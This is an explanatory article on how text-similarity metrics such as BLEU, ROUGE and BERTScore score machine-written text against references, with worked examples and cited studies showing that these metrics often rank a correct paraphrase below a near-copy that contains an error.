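# Why text-similarity metrics such as BERTScore miss paraphrases, and when human preference studies are needed

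## What it means to score a text against a reference

Text-similarity metrics are formulas and models that score a machine-written text by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Researchers in natural language generation, which includes machine translation, summarization and dialogue, have relied on them for more than twenty years, mainly because a program computes the scores in seconds and human evaluation can take weeks. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced one of the best-known metrics in *BERTScore* (2019) to give credit when two texts express the same meaning in different words. BERTScore does this better than the older word-counting metrics, which do it badly, but it is still far from reliable. It often gives a correct paraphrase a lower score than a sentence that repeats the human text almost word for word but gets a fact wrong. Anyone who reads these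 scores therefore needs to know when they can replace human readers.

Most inputs have more than one good output. For example, one translator might render the German sentence "Der Stadtrat hat den Plan am Montag abgelehnt" as "The city council rejected the plan on Monday", while another writes "On Monday, councillors voted the plan down." Both are right, but a test set often contains only one of them. The text used as the correct answer is called the reference, and a system's output is called a candidate. A reference-based metric scores the candidate by its similarity to the reference. If the first translation is the reference, the second is a paraphrase of it, and its score depends on how closely it resembles the first. A third sentence, "The city council approved the plan on Monday", resembles the reference much more closely but reports the opposite of what happened. It is a near-copy,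 a sentence that shares almost all the reference's words but has an error in a crucial one.

### Counting shared words

The simplest metrics measure lexical overlap, the share of words or word sequences that two texts have in common. They first split each text into tokens. For a hand count, tokens are words without capitals or punctuation, though language models often split rare words into smaller pieces. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "the plan" is a 2-gram, or bigram. Precision is the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the fraction of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. A very short text can have high precision and a very long one high recall, so many metrics combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

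The paraphrase has seven tokens, and four of them ("on", "Monday", "the", "plan") occur in the reference, so precision is 4/7. The reference has eight tokens, so recall is 4/8 and F1 is 0.53. Only two of the paraphrase's six bigrams match, "on Monday" and "the plan", and none of its trigrams do. The near-copy shares seven of its eight tokens with the reference, so precision and recall are both 7/8 and F1 is 0.88.

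BLEU, the "bilingual evaluation understudy", builds on precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed it for developers of translation systems, who needed to check the effect of daily changes and could not wait for human evaluations. Plain precision has an obvious loophole: the candidate "the the the the the the the" scores 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", since every one of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the largest number of times the word occurs in any single reference, which brings the score down to 2/7. It computes this clipped precision for n-grams of one to four words, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies by a brevity penalty for candidates that are too short:

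BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Here c is the total length of the candidates and r is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each candidate. The penalty takes the place of recall, which Papineni and colleagues left out because BLEU allows several references per sentence and a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. If three references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of their words than "I always do" but is a worse translation.

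ROUGE, short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation" (Lin, 2004), applied the idea to summaries. The shift to recall makes sense because omissions are a constant concern in summarization. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the candidate shares with a human summary, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are the usual choices. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The package also includes ROUGE-W, a weighted version of ROUGE-L, and ROUGE-S, which counts word pairs. Many papers now report the F1 version of these measures, so "recall-oriented" can be misleading. Word order greatly lowers the paraphrase's ROUGE-L score because "on Monday" comes first in one sentence and last in the other, which leaves a longest shared sequence of two words.

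METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005, is the word-counting metric that comes closest to handling paraphrase. According to Zhang and colleagues, it computes precision and recall on single words, but when it finds no exact match it tries word stems (so "running" can match "run"), then synonyms, then entries in a paraphrase table. A later version also weights content words differently from function words. These features depend on outside resources, and Zhang and colleagues found the full set available for only five languages. Even with looser matching, METEOR can still misjudge paraphrases. They report that with "people like foreign cars" as the reference, both BLEU and METEOR score the irrelevant sentence "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, above the correct paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares one.

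The scores for the council example, against the single reference, come out as follows.

| | Paraphrase (correct) | Near-copy (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram precision | 4/7 = 0.57 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Unigram recall | 4/8 = 0.50 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Bigram precision | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.50 |

BLEU is zero for the paraphrase because the formula multiplies the four precisions together, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues knew the geometric mean was harsh in this way, but expected it to matter very rarely on a test set of reasonable size. People who want scores for single sentences use a smoothed version. If the second translator's sentence had been the reference, it would score a perfect 1 on ROUGE and BLEU, and the first translator's would score poorly.

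Other families of metrics are designed to capture more than whether words are spelled the same. Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore replace each token with a contextual embedding, a list of numbers by which a language model represents the token in its sentence, and measure how close the lists are. Trained metrics such as BLEURT and COMET learn from human ratings how to score a candidate. Reference-free metrics score the candidate without a human-written answer, either alone or against its input, such as the article that a summary condenses. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts, with or without a reference.

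Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, find that lexical metrics, which count matching words, are most useful when the output is short or has to match the reference closely. Neither condition holds in the council example.

### What the scores have to agree with

A metric such as BLEU is useful to the extent that it predicts what competent readers would think of a text. Researchers therefore nearly always test metrics by collecting human judgements and comparing them with the metrics' scores.

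The most familiar format is a rating scale. In the BLEU experiments, Papineni and colleagues had ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese rate translations of Chinese news sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ratings show how good a text is as well as which of two is better, but one judge may give a 3 to a text that another would give a 4. The BLEU team handled this problem by comparing each judge's ratings of the same sentence across systems.

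Ranking avoids the problem by asking judges to put several texts in order. A less demanding variant asks them to pick only the best and the worst. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues (2025) had three master's students rate nine summaries of each document on four criteria and then name the best and the worst. In a pairwise preference judgement, the judge picks the better of two texts produced for the same input. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Pairwise choices are easy to explain to judges and don't require them to agree on what a 4 means, but they don't show whether both texts are excellent or both are poor.

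Researchers differ in which of these formats they use. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent conference papers that had people evaluate long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format, used in 26% of the papers, followed by pairwise comparison and Likert scales (graded answers, typically from 1 to 5) at 22% each and numeric scales at 21%. Only 3% used ranking. Among the papers that reported these numbers, the median was three annotators and 170 samples.

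Researchers then compute the correlation between the human judgements and the metric's scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the two sets of numbers lie on a straight line, and runs from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ uses only the order. It is the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the humans rank the same way, minus the number they rank oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. The council example is one such pair, and every measure in the table ranks it in the opposite order to the humans.

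It matters a great deal what the correlation is computed over. At the segment level, each data point is a single text, usually one sentence or one summary, and the correlation tells how far a score on that text can be trusted. At the system level, each data point is a whole system, with its scores averaged over the test set. Papineni and colleagues worked at the system level. They compared three commercial translation programs with two human translators on about 500 sentences, and the BLEU scores were 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.26, the same order in which the English-speaking judges placed them. (The best human translator, in other words, got about a quarter of the maximum. A BLEU score is not a percentage of correctness.)

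BLEU's designers also said that it needs to match human judgement only on average over a test set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if all the references use "economy of East Asia". They argued that such mismatches affect every system alike, and that references from translators with different styles even them out, so the effect cancels when one compares systems.

If a metric's unfair deductions fall at random, averaging over hundreds of sentences reduces their effect, and a metric that is nearly useless on single sentences can still rank systems well. But if one system paraphrases freely and its rival sticks to the phrasing that human references tend to use, the first system unfairly loses points on sentence after sentence. A larger test set then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A high system-level correlation among systems that write alike is therefore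 weak evidence about systems that write differently, and weaker still about any single text. According to Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were first validated only at the system level, whereas METEOR and BERTScore had segment-level tests from the start.

### How much work rests on these metrics

Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on language generation included a structured quantitative test. Twenty years later, reviewers expected BLEU scores in translation papers and ROUGE scores in summarization papers. Reiter thinks the case for measuring quality by similarity to a reference has since become much weaker, because a system may write better than the person who wrote the reference.

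Researchers still score texts against references despite doubts about the practice. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarization papers from three conference series in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. These figures slightly understate the metrics' use among papers that evaluated system output, since some of the surveyed papers evaluated none.

A much larger count appeared in 2026. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation details from the papers of four conference series between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 of them that generate open-ended text. About 95% use automatic metrics. BLEU is slipping in its home territory, from 88.6% of translation papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET had reached 39.0%. Over the same years human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% of all the papers,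 and LLM judges went from almost nothing to 46%. Only 26% of the translation papers include any human evaluation. (The extraction makes mistakes, but on whether a paper used human evaluation it agreed with human annotators for 90% of a 110-paper sample.)

Yang and colleagues also checked by hand whether authors say what their metrics are supposed to measure, such as fluency, accuracy or coverage. In 50 papers with 183 mentions of metrics, both annotators found a stated criterion for only 21% of the mentions. The figure was 12% for BLEU and zero for BERTScore.

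People outside computer science also use these scores to decide whether a system is fit for a job. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) scores machine-written patient summaries against physicians' own with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, and adds a review by expert physicians. It takes a higher BLEU or ROUGE score as a sign that the summary captured more of the reference's information, an inference that fails in the city council example. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) had no such review. Its researchers considered assessment by clinicians the most direct measure of a summary's quality, but it would have taken too long and too few experts were available. They used a variant of ROUGE instead, arguing that medical terms should survive word for word because a paraphrase of a critical term can introduce an error that embedding-based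 similarity may not reflect.

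## How BERTScore computes its number, and where a paraphrase loses points

Like the word-counting metrics, BERTScore pairs each token of one text with a token of the other and turns the pairings into precision, recall and F1. BLEU and ROUGE count only identical tokens as matches, whereas BERTScore gives every pair a degree of similarity, so a synonym can earn nearly as much as a repetition. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" gets a good deal of credit, as Zhang and colleagues intended. But their example compared the paraphrase with an irrelevant sentence. It is much harder for the paraphrase to outscore a near-copy such as "people dislike foreign cars", largely because of how the score is calculated.

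### The steps of the calculation

The embeddings come from BERT, a language model trained to fill in words hidden from ordinary text, or from one of its relatives. For English, the metric's software uses RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same kind. The model splits a sentence into tokens and passes them through 24 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, a list of numbers, using information from the other tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

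BERTScore takes the vectors from the 17th layer. Zhang and colleagues chose it because scores from that layer agreed best with human ratings of translations from 2016. In all the models they tried, agreement dropped in the final layers. The software now supports about 130 models, and Zhang and colleagues recommend one called DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI over their own default to anyone who wants the closest agreement with human ratings. A published BERTScore is therefore hard to interpret unless the model and layer come with it. (The default model also cuts off any text after 510 tokens, so an error late in a long document has no effect on the score at all.)

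Next comes the similarity of two tokens, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The program computes it for every pairing of a candidate token with a reference token. Then it matches greedily. Each token gets the most similar token in the other text as its partner, even if that partner already has others. If the reference tokens have the vectors x₁ to xₘ and the candidate tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

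recall: R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision: P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Recall averages the best-match similarity scores of the reference's tokens, and precision averages those of the candidate's tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting it.

Two refinements are optional. One weights each token by its rarity, on the theory that a match on "imported" is more informative than a match on "the". The weight is the inverse document frequency, or idf. If M is the number of references in the test set, then

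idf(w) = −log(number of references that contain w / M)

and weighted recall is

R = Σᵢ idf(xᵢ) × maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(xᵢ).

Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens, though the weights still come from the references. A candidate token that appears in no reference would get an infinite weight, so the program adds one to the counts. In *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, an independent reimplementation, the weight is log((M + 1) / (count + 1)).

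The other refinement, baseline rescaling, stretches the scores over a wider range:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average BERTScore of unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for each language and model from a million random pairs of sentences from web pages. After rescaling, two random sentences score 0 on average, and a perfect match still scores 1.

In an example that Zhang and colleagues give with the software, the same texts have a raw F1 of 0.959333 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759045, so b is about 0.831 for the English default. Precision and recall have their own baselines, both also about 0.831 or 0.832.

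### A worked example

Suppose the model produced the similarities below for the paraphrase. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and each word counts as one token.

| Candidate \ reference | people | like | foreign | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| prefer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| imported | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| cars | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

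Recall is the average of the highest values in each column, and precision is the average of the highest values in each row. Here both sets of values are 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.98, so precision, recall and F1 are all 3.73 / 4 = 0.9325. The two occurrences of "cars" score below 1 because their vectors also depend on the neighbouring words, which differ. With b rounded to 0.83, the rescaled score is (0.9325 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.60.

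The near-copy "people dislike foreign cars" repeats three words. Let those score 0.98 each, and let "dislike" score 0.94 against "like".

| | Best matches (invented) | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.9325 | 0.60 |
| people dislike foreign cars | 0.98, 0.94, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The near-copy with the opposite meaning therefore scores well above the paraphrase. Lowering the 0.94 similarity between "like" and "dislike" would not help much. Relative to a score of 0.98 for each word, the paraphrase loses a total of 0.19 on its three changed words, while the near-copy loses 0.04 on its one. To bring the near-copy down to the paraphrase's level, the similarity of "dislike" and "like" would have to fall to 0.79, which is below what a typical token gets from its best match in a random sentence. If "dislike" were replaced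 by an unrelated word with a similarity of 0.83, and the other three similarities stayed the same, the resulting nonsense sentence would score 0.9425, still higher than the paraphrase.

The numbers are specific to this example, but the pattern is general. A score of 1 requires every token to have a counterpart whose vector points in exactly the same direction, so only a verbatim copy is guaranteed to reach it. Each reworded part of a paraphrase lowers the score a little, and these losses add up. An error lowers the score only through the word it changes and the effect on neighbouring words' vectors. The formula doesn't account for how much a word matters to the truth of the sentence, and a longer sentence dilutes the error further. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the 0.04 lost on "dislike" lowers the raw score by 0.002 and the rescaled score by about 0.01.

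Idf weighting doesn't improve the paraphrase's score either. If each word of "people like foreign cars" appears in nine of a test set's 999 references and none of the new words appears in any, the new words get a weight of log 1000 and the old ones log 100, a ratio of 3 to 2. The paraphrase's precision falls from 0.9325 to 0.928, and the near-copy's from 0.97 to 0.967. The gap widens slightly because the references often lack the words that a paraphrase brings in, and idf gives those words the largest weight. Zhang and colleagues found that idf clearly helped with image captions but made no consistent difference in translation, and they left it off for most of their experiments.

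### Where the points go

The vectors encode which word was used as well as what it means. A model trained to fill in a hidden word must predict that exact word, so its vectors have to distinguish "foreign" from "imported" even where either would fit. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared occurrences of the same word in different contexts in BERT, RoBERTa and two other models. After they removed the five most dominant of each vector's 768 numbers, occurrences of the same word were highly similar in every layer. They concluded that information about word identity is preserved throughout the network. BERTScore therefore gives a repeated word an advantage over a synonym, regardless of which is the better translation.

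Words with opposite meanings have the reverse problem because they tend to appear in similar contexts. "Like", "dislike", "buy" and "avoid" all fit in "People ___ foreign cars", so a model that learns only from context is likely to give them similar vectors. The surrounding text does differ somewhat, which gives the model some evidence to separate them. The same is true of weekdays and the names of languages. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to their references, once using human ratings and once using BERTScore. A translation that changed the closing of Hungary's border from Monday night to Tuesday ranked 413th by human ratings and 135th by BERTScore. Another said that newcomers lacked English, where the reference said German, and ranked 558th and 131st.

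BERTScore can also underrate a translation that gives a measurement in different units from the reference. One translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in, and it ranked 124th by human ratings and 551st by BERTScore.

Paraphrases often change the number of words too. One writer may use "currently" where another uses "at the moment". A human reader matches the whole phrase to the word, but BERTScore can only match individual tokens. It matches "currently" to one of the three tokens, perhaps "moment", and matches "at" and "the" separately, though the other sentence may contain nothing similar to them. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking, a translation with exactly this change, which also said that men "predominate" where the reference called them the majority, ranked 77th with the raters and 525th with BERTScore. Another translation, which changed "multiple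 variables at play" to "several variables play a role", ranked 30th with the raters and 446th with BERTScore.

Greedy matching is unlikely to be the main reason paraphrases lose points. MoverScore, a well-known alternative, treats the comparison as a transport problem. It finds the way to move one text's token weights onto the other's with the least total distance, so a token can divide its weight among several partners. Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways of matching using the same embeddings and settings, and found no consistent gain from the more elaborate one. Both methods depend on the same token similarities, so if "currently" isn't close to any of the three words in "at the moment", dividing its weight among them won't make it closer.

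A paraphrase also loses points when it adds or omits detail. Suppose the candidate reads "consumers nowadays prefer imported cars" and the best match for "nowadays" scores 0.84. If the other matches don't change, recall stays at 0.9325, but precision falls to 0.914 and the rescaled F1 is 0.55 instead of 0.60. The penalty is the same whether the addition is invented or is a correct detail from the source that the reference leaves out. Omissions lower recall in the same way, but sometimes by far too little. For the reference "His car was still running in the driveway", human raters ranked the candidate "His car was still in the driveway" 299th, while BERTScore ranked it 49th. Precision is close to its maximum because every word of the candidate appears in the reference, and recall drops only slightly because "running" is one of the reference's eight tokens.

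Even "running" scores above zero, because greedy matching pairs every token with the most similar one available, and with this model even a poor match scores about 0.8. The standard formula has no threshold below which a match counts as zero. It also lacks BLEU's clipping, so one reference token can match any number of candidate tokens. Nor does it check word order. "The doctor called the nurse" and "the nurse called the doctor" contain the same tokens, so they can score below 1 only because the surrounding words change the tokens' vectors.

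### Why the scores crowd together near the top

BERTScore's scale runs from −1 to 1, but Zhang, Kishore and Wu note in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Even unrelated sentences can get 0.83, because the vectors of contextual models don't spread evenly in all directions. If they did, two random vectors would have a cosine near 0. This unevenness, called anisotropy, is usually measured by the average cosine of randomly chosen words. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) subtracted this average from the raw similarities before interpreting them, which is similar to baseline rescaling.

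Timkey and van Schijndel traced the effect to its source. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, that is, for each position in the two lists of numbers:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| × |v|)

Timkey and van Schijndel calculated how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. They tested RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of BERTScore's default model. In layer 10, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for RoBERTa-base, the average cosine was 0.69. A single dimension contributed 70% of this average, and three of the 768 contributed 95%. Timkey and van Schijndel call these dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions". In Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, the average was 0.13 and no dimension stood out.

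A simplified model shows what this does to the scores. Imagine that every token's vector consists of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own at right angles to it, and that the shared part accounts for a fraction s of the squared length. Then

cos(x, y) = s + (1 − s) × (cosine of the two tokens' own parts).

With s = 0.7, two tokens whose own parts have nothing in common still get 0.70. Own parts with a cosine of 0.5 give 0.85, and with 0.9 they give 0.97. The range from "unrelated" to "nearly identical" therefore fits into the top third of the scale. BERTScore's baseline is higher still because it matches each token to the most similar token in the other sentence, and the best of twenty poor matches scores well above their average.

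A model can have a high average cosine and still tell words apart. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) point out in *IsoScore* that the average largely reflects where the cloud of vectors is centred. Subtracting the mean from every vector lowers the average cosine to about 0 without changing the points' positions relative to one another. If the high average came only from a constant offset, it would be harmless.

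But the rogue dimensions also vary from token to token. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from layer 10 of RoBERTa-base, the similarities computed from the other 765 explained only 28% of the variance in the original ones. Much of the difference in similarity between pairs of tokens thus comes from a few dimensions, whose values depend strongly on things like whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the text. Standardising the dimensions, so that each has mean 0 and the same spread, brought the similarities of word pairs closer to human judgements in almost all layers. It also removed the apparent decline in the last layers, which suggests that those layers still represented meaning but the rogue dimensions had obscured it. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found something similar for whole sentences. For nine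 models with a few dominant directions, the average rank correlation between cosine and the correct labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 when Parupudi removed the top ten directions, while removing ten random ones had almost no effect. Both results concern simpler measures than BERTScore, so they suggest that it could be improved, but not by how much.

### What rescaling changes

Baseline rescaling does much less than standardising. It leaves the vectors unchanged and adjusts only the finished score, subtracting b and then dividing by 1 − b. Because 1 − b is positive, the ranking of texts stays the same, as do Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients. In the worked example, the gap grows from 0.0375 to 0.22, but every other gap grows by the same factor of about 5.9, so the near-copy keeps the same relative lead.

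Rescaling makes the scores easier to read. A reader may well take a raw score of 0.9325 for 93% correct, while the rescaled 0.60 may prompt them to ask what 0 and 1 stand for. Rescaling also helps with comparisons between languages, because b differs so much from model to model. Zhang and colleagues report a raw F1 of 0.867 for an English-to-German translation system and a rescaled F1 of 0.66, which implies a baseline of only about 0.61 for their German scoring, done with a multilingual model. An English text with the same raw score would rescale to 0.21. Still, a rescaled score of 0 means "as similar as two random sentences", and no point on the scale means "wrong".

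### Similarity above 99%, entailment below 10%

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a raw similarity score can be in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*. They had four open language models answer 11,515 questions posted on the forum r/AskReddit in September 2025, each in under 50 words. As references, they used summaries of the human replies, written by one of the four models. They averaged RoBERTa-large's token vectors into one vector for each text and took the cosine between the answer's vector and the reference's. The average cosine was between 99.1% and 99.5% for all four models. But when a separate model judged whether each answer followed logically from the summary, contradicted it or did neither, it found that only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers followed and 86% to 90% did neither.

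Unlike BERTScore, this cosine compares two averages instead of matching tokens. Averaging makes the crowding worse because it cancels much of what is particular to each word and leaves what all the words share. Parupudi measured the same kind of cosine for RoBERTa-base and got 0.954 for random pairs of sentences. Krishnappa and colleagues interpret their 99% as a sign that the models preserve meaning while changing nearly all the words, but their own examples make this hard to accept. In one, a model asked for the strangest unsolved mystery named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The summary of the replies mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a lost TV remote but not Earhart, yet the cosine was 99.52%. In another, a list of office words ("Hello, thanks, please, can you, need, update" and so on) reached 97.95% against a summary describing the kinds of replies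 people gave.

They also computed BERTScore and got an average F1 of 83.3% to 84.8%, which they consider high too. Rescaled with the default baseline of 0.831, these averages drop to between 0.01 and 0.10, barely above the score for random sentence pairs, and the Earhart answer falls just below zero. On these texts, rescaled BERTScore is much more conservative than the other measure.

The contrast shows that an answer can have almost the same average vector as a summary that doesn't entail it. The low entailment figures don't show that the answers were bad. "Amelia Earhart" is a good reply to the question, and it need not follow from a summary of what other people wrote.

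### What the formula leaves open

This arithmetic doesn't show how often a near-copy with an error outscores a correct paraphrase. That rate depends on how many words people and systems change when they paraphrase, and on how close synonyms and opposites lie in the 17th layer of a particular model. If the correct sentence had been "people prefer foreign cars", so that each candidate differed from the reference by one word, the ranking would depend almost entirely on whether "prefer" or "dislike" is closer to "like", which can only be found by running the model. Zhang and colleagues chose their translations from German as cases where the rankings disagreed, so those examples can't be used to estimate the rate either. Estimating it requires a large set of references, each with a correct paraphrase and a near-copy that contains a known error, and a count of how often the metric scores the near-copy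 higher.

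## Experiments with matched sentences: paraphrases against near-copies that contain errors

In an experiment with matched sentences, a metric passes if it scores the correct paraphrase above the near-copy with the error. Random scores would pass half the time. *ALEE* (2026) uses the same kind of pass rate, called triplet accuracy, to test multilingual embedding models.

The results depend on the sentences chosen. A metric that passes when the paraphrase changes two words may fail when it changes ten, and a wrong sentence that shares half the reference's words is much easier to catch than one that shares all of them. BERTScore's pass rate has ranged from 44% to 100% within a single dataset, depending on which sentence served as the reference.

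### Three datasets of right and wrong sentences

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) tested whether BERTScore meets three conditions for a good metric. Two correct translations of the same sentence should score close to 1 against each other, a translation with errors should score lower than a correct one, and a bad translation should score lower than a less bad one. They used the standard BERTScore software with rescaling on three datasets built by other researchers for other purposes.

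TQ-AutoTest contains German sentences that each illustrate a known difficulty for translation programs, such as an ambiguous word, along with correct and incorrect English translations. BERTScore gave pairs of correct translations an average similarity of 0.815, and it ranked the correct translation above the incorrect ones in 75.5% of cases. It always did so for ambiguous words and multi-word expressions, where a mistranslation usually puts an obviously wrong word into the sentence. But it did so for only 42.9% of the items about function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "the") and 40% of those about punctuation. In one item, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative is "You're crazy, right?", and the incorrect version is "You're crazy, are not you?", which differs from the reference only in expanding a contraction. The percentages for single categories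 are rough because Hanna and Bojar kept categories with as few as five examples.

BLEU passed 36.2% of the same items, which is about what guessing would achieve. In 71% of the items there were two wrong versions and the right one had to beat both, so random scores would pass 0.29 × 1/2 + 0.71 × 1/3 = 38% of the time. (Many of these short sentences probably have no four-word run in common with the reference. Without smoothing they all get a BLEU of zero, and a tie counted as a failure.)

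The second dataset, PE2rr, is more informative about paraphrase. Its incorrect sentences are real machine translations from German. Each comes with two correct English versions, an independent translation and a post-edit (the machine's output corrected by a person). In one item, the machine wrote that women in Burkina Faso "are branded as witches, usually some common social features". The post-editor inserted "who" and "have" and kept the rest of the wording. The independent translation reads "Women declared as witches in Burkina Faso usually have several common characteristics."

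Hanna and Bojar could therefore test the same machine output twice, once with each correct version as the reference.

| Reference | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate | BERTScore passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent translation | post-edit | machine output | 97–100% |
| post-edit | independent translation | machine output | 44–50% for six error types, 73% for untranslated words |

When the reference is the independent translation, both candidates are worded differently from it, and they differ from each other only where the machine made errors. BERTScore almost always gave the correct candidate the higher score. When the reference is the post-edit, the machine output is a near-copy of it and the correct candidate is worded differently. This difference in wording lowers the correct candidate's score about as much as the errors lower the machine output's. BERTScore was more accurate here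 when the machine output contained more errors, but for most error types it did no better than chance. BLEU's accuracy was below 50% for every error type with the independent reference and below 13% with the post-edit.

The two correct versions in PE2rr scored only 0.587 against each other on average, far below the 1 that the first condition requires. The third dataset consists of essays by non-native writers of English, with each sentence corrected independently by several annotators. Hanna and Bojar used one annotator's version as the reference and scored another's against it with some of the corrections left out. Sentences with five remaining errors averaged 0.812, almost the same as two correct translations in TQ-AutoTest and far above two correct translations in PE2rr. All versions of an essay sentence come from the same original and share most of its wording, which evidently affects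 the score more than five grammatical mistakes do.

The essay scores fell as the number of errors rose, from 0.841 with one error to 0.812 with five, and Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore can rank bad sentences by how bad they are. Their figures support this only weakly. The averages for five errors come from more badly written sentences, and fully corrected versions of those sentences also scored lower by the same amount, from 0.850 to 0.821. The average gap between faulty and corrected versions was 0.009 with either one error or five, and somewhat larger in between.

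They also suggest that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than closely related ones. The PE2rr results seem to show the opposite, since BERTScore was nearly perfect when the two candidates were almost identical and failed when the correct one had a distinct style.

### How much of the score is shared words

Those pass rates come from a few hundred sentences at most. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated how far the scores follow shared words, and how far they follow meaning, over large collections of sentence pairs. They fitted a linear regression:

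metric score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × lexical overlap + δ × morphology + error

The "meaning" variable is a human rating of how well one sentence expresses the meaning of the other. Syntax is a comparison of the shapes of their grammatical trees, lexical overlap is BLEU's clipped precision for single words, and morphology is a rough measure of whether the words have similar grammatical forms. Kaster and colleagues standardised every variable, so a coefficient of 0.61 means that the score rises by 0.61 standard deviations when that variable rises by one standard deviation and the others stay constant.

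The regression used translations from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and English sentence pairs from the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark, which people rated for similarity. The table gives the two largest influences for four metrics. Sentence-BERT is a model that turns a sentence into one vector.

| | Translations: lexical overlap | Translations: meaning | Similarity pairs: lexical overlap | Similarity pairs: meaning |
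|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| MoverScore | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| BLEURT | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

On both kinds of text, BERTScore correlates more strongly with the number of shared words than with the human ratings, while BLEURT correlates more strongly with the human ratings.

Human ratings of single sentences are noisy, and noise in one variable of a regression shrinks its coefficient and shifts part of its effect to related variables. Good translations tend to share more words with the reference than bad ones, so BERTScore's coefficient of 0.61 probably reflects meaning in part. BLEURT's coefficient of 0.48 may be inflated, since its designers trained it on ratings from the same conference. But the noise affects all four metrics, and the difference between BERTScore and BLEURT is even larger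 on the similarity pairs, which don't come from that conference.

If BERTScore depends so much on shared words, it should give a high score to a wrong sentence that uses the right words. Kaster and colleagues built 1,452 triples to test this, each with an original sentence, a paraphrase and a wrong version. They took German sentences that professional translators had paraphrased as freely as they could without changing the meaning, and translated both the originals and the paraphrases into English with Google Translate. To make the wrong version, they randomly shuffled the nouns of the original. For example, "Kovacic did a quick give-and-go at midfield" had the paraphrase "Kovacic managed a quick one-two in midfield" and the wrong version "Kovacic did a quick midfield at give-and-go". On average, the paraphrases had a lexical overlap of 0.49 with the original, and the shuffled sentences 0.99.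 The metrics, including BERTScore, clearly scored the shuffled sentences higher.

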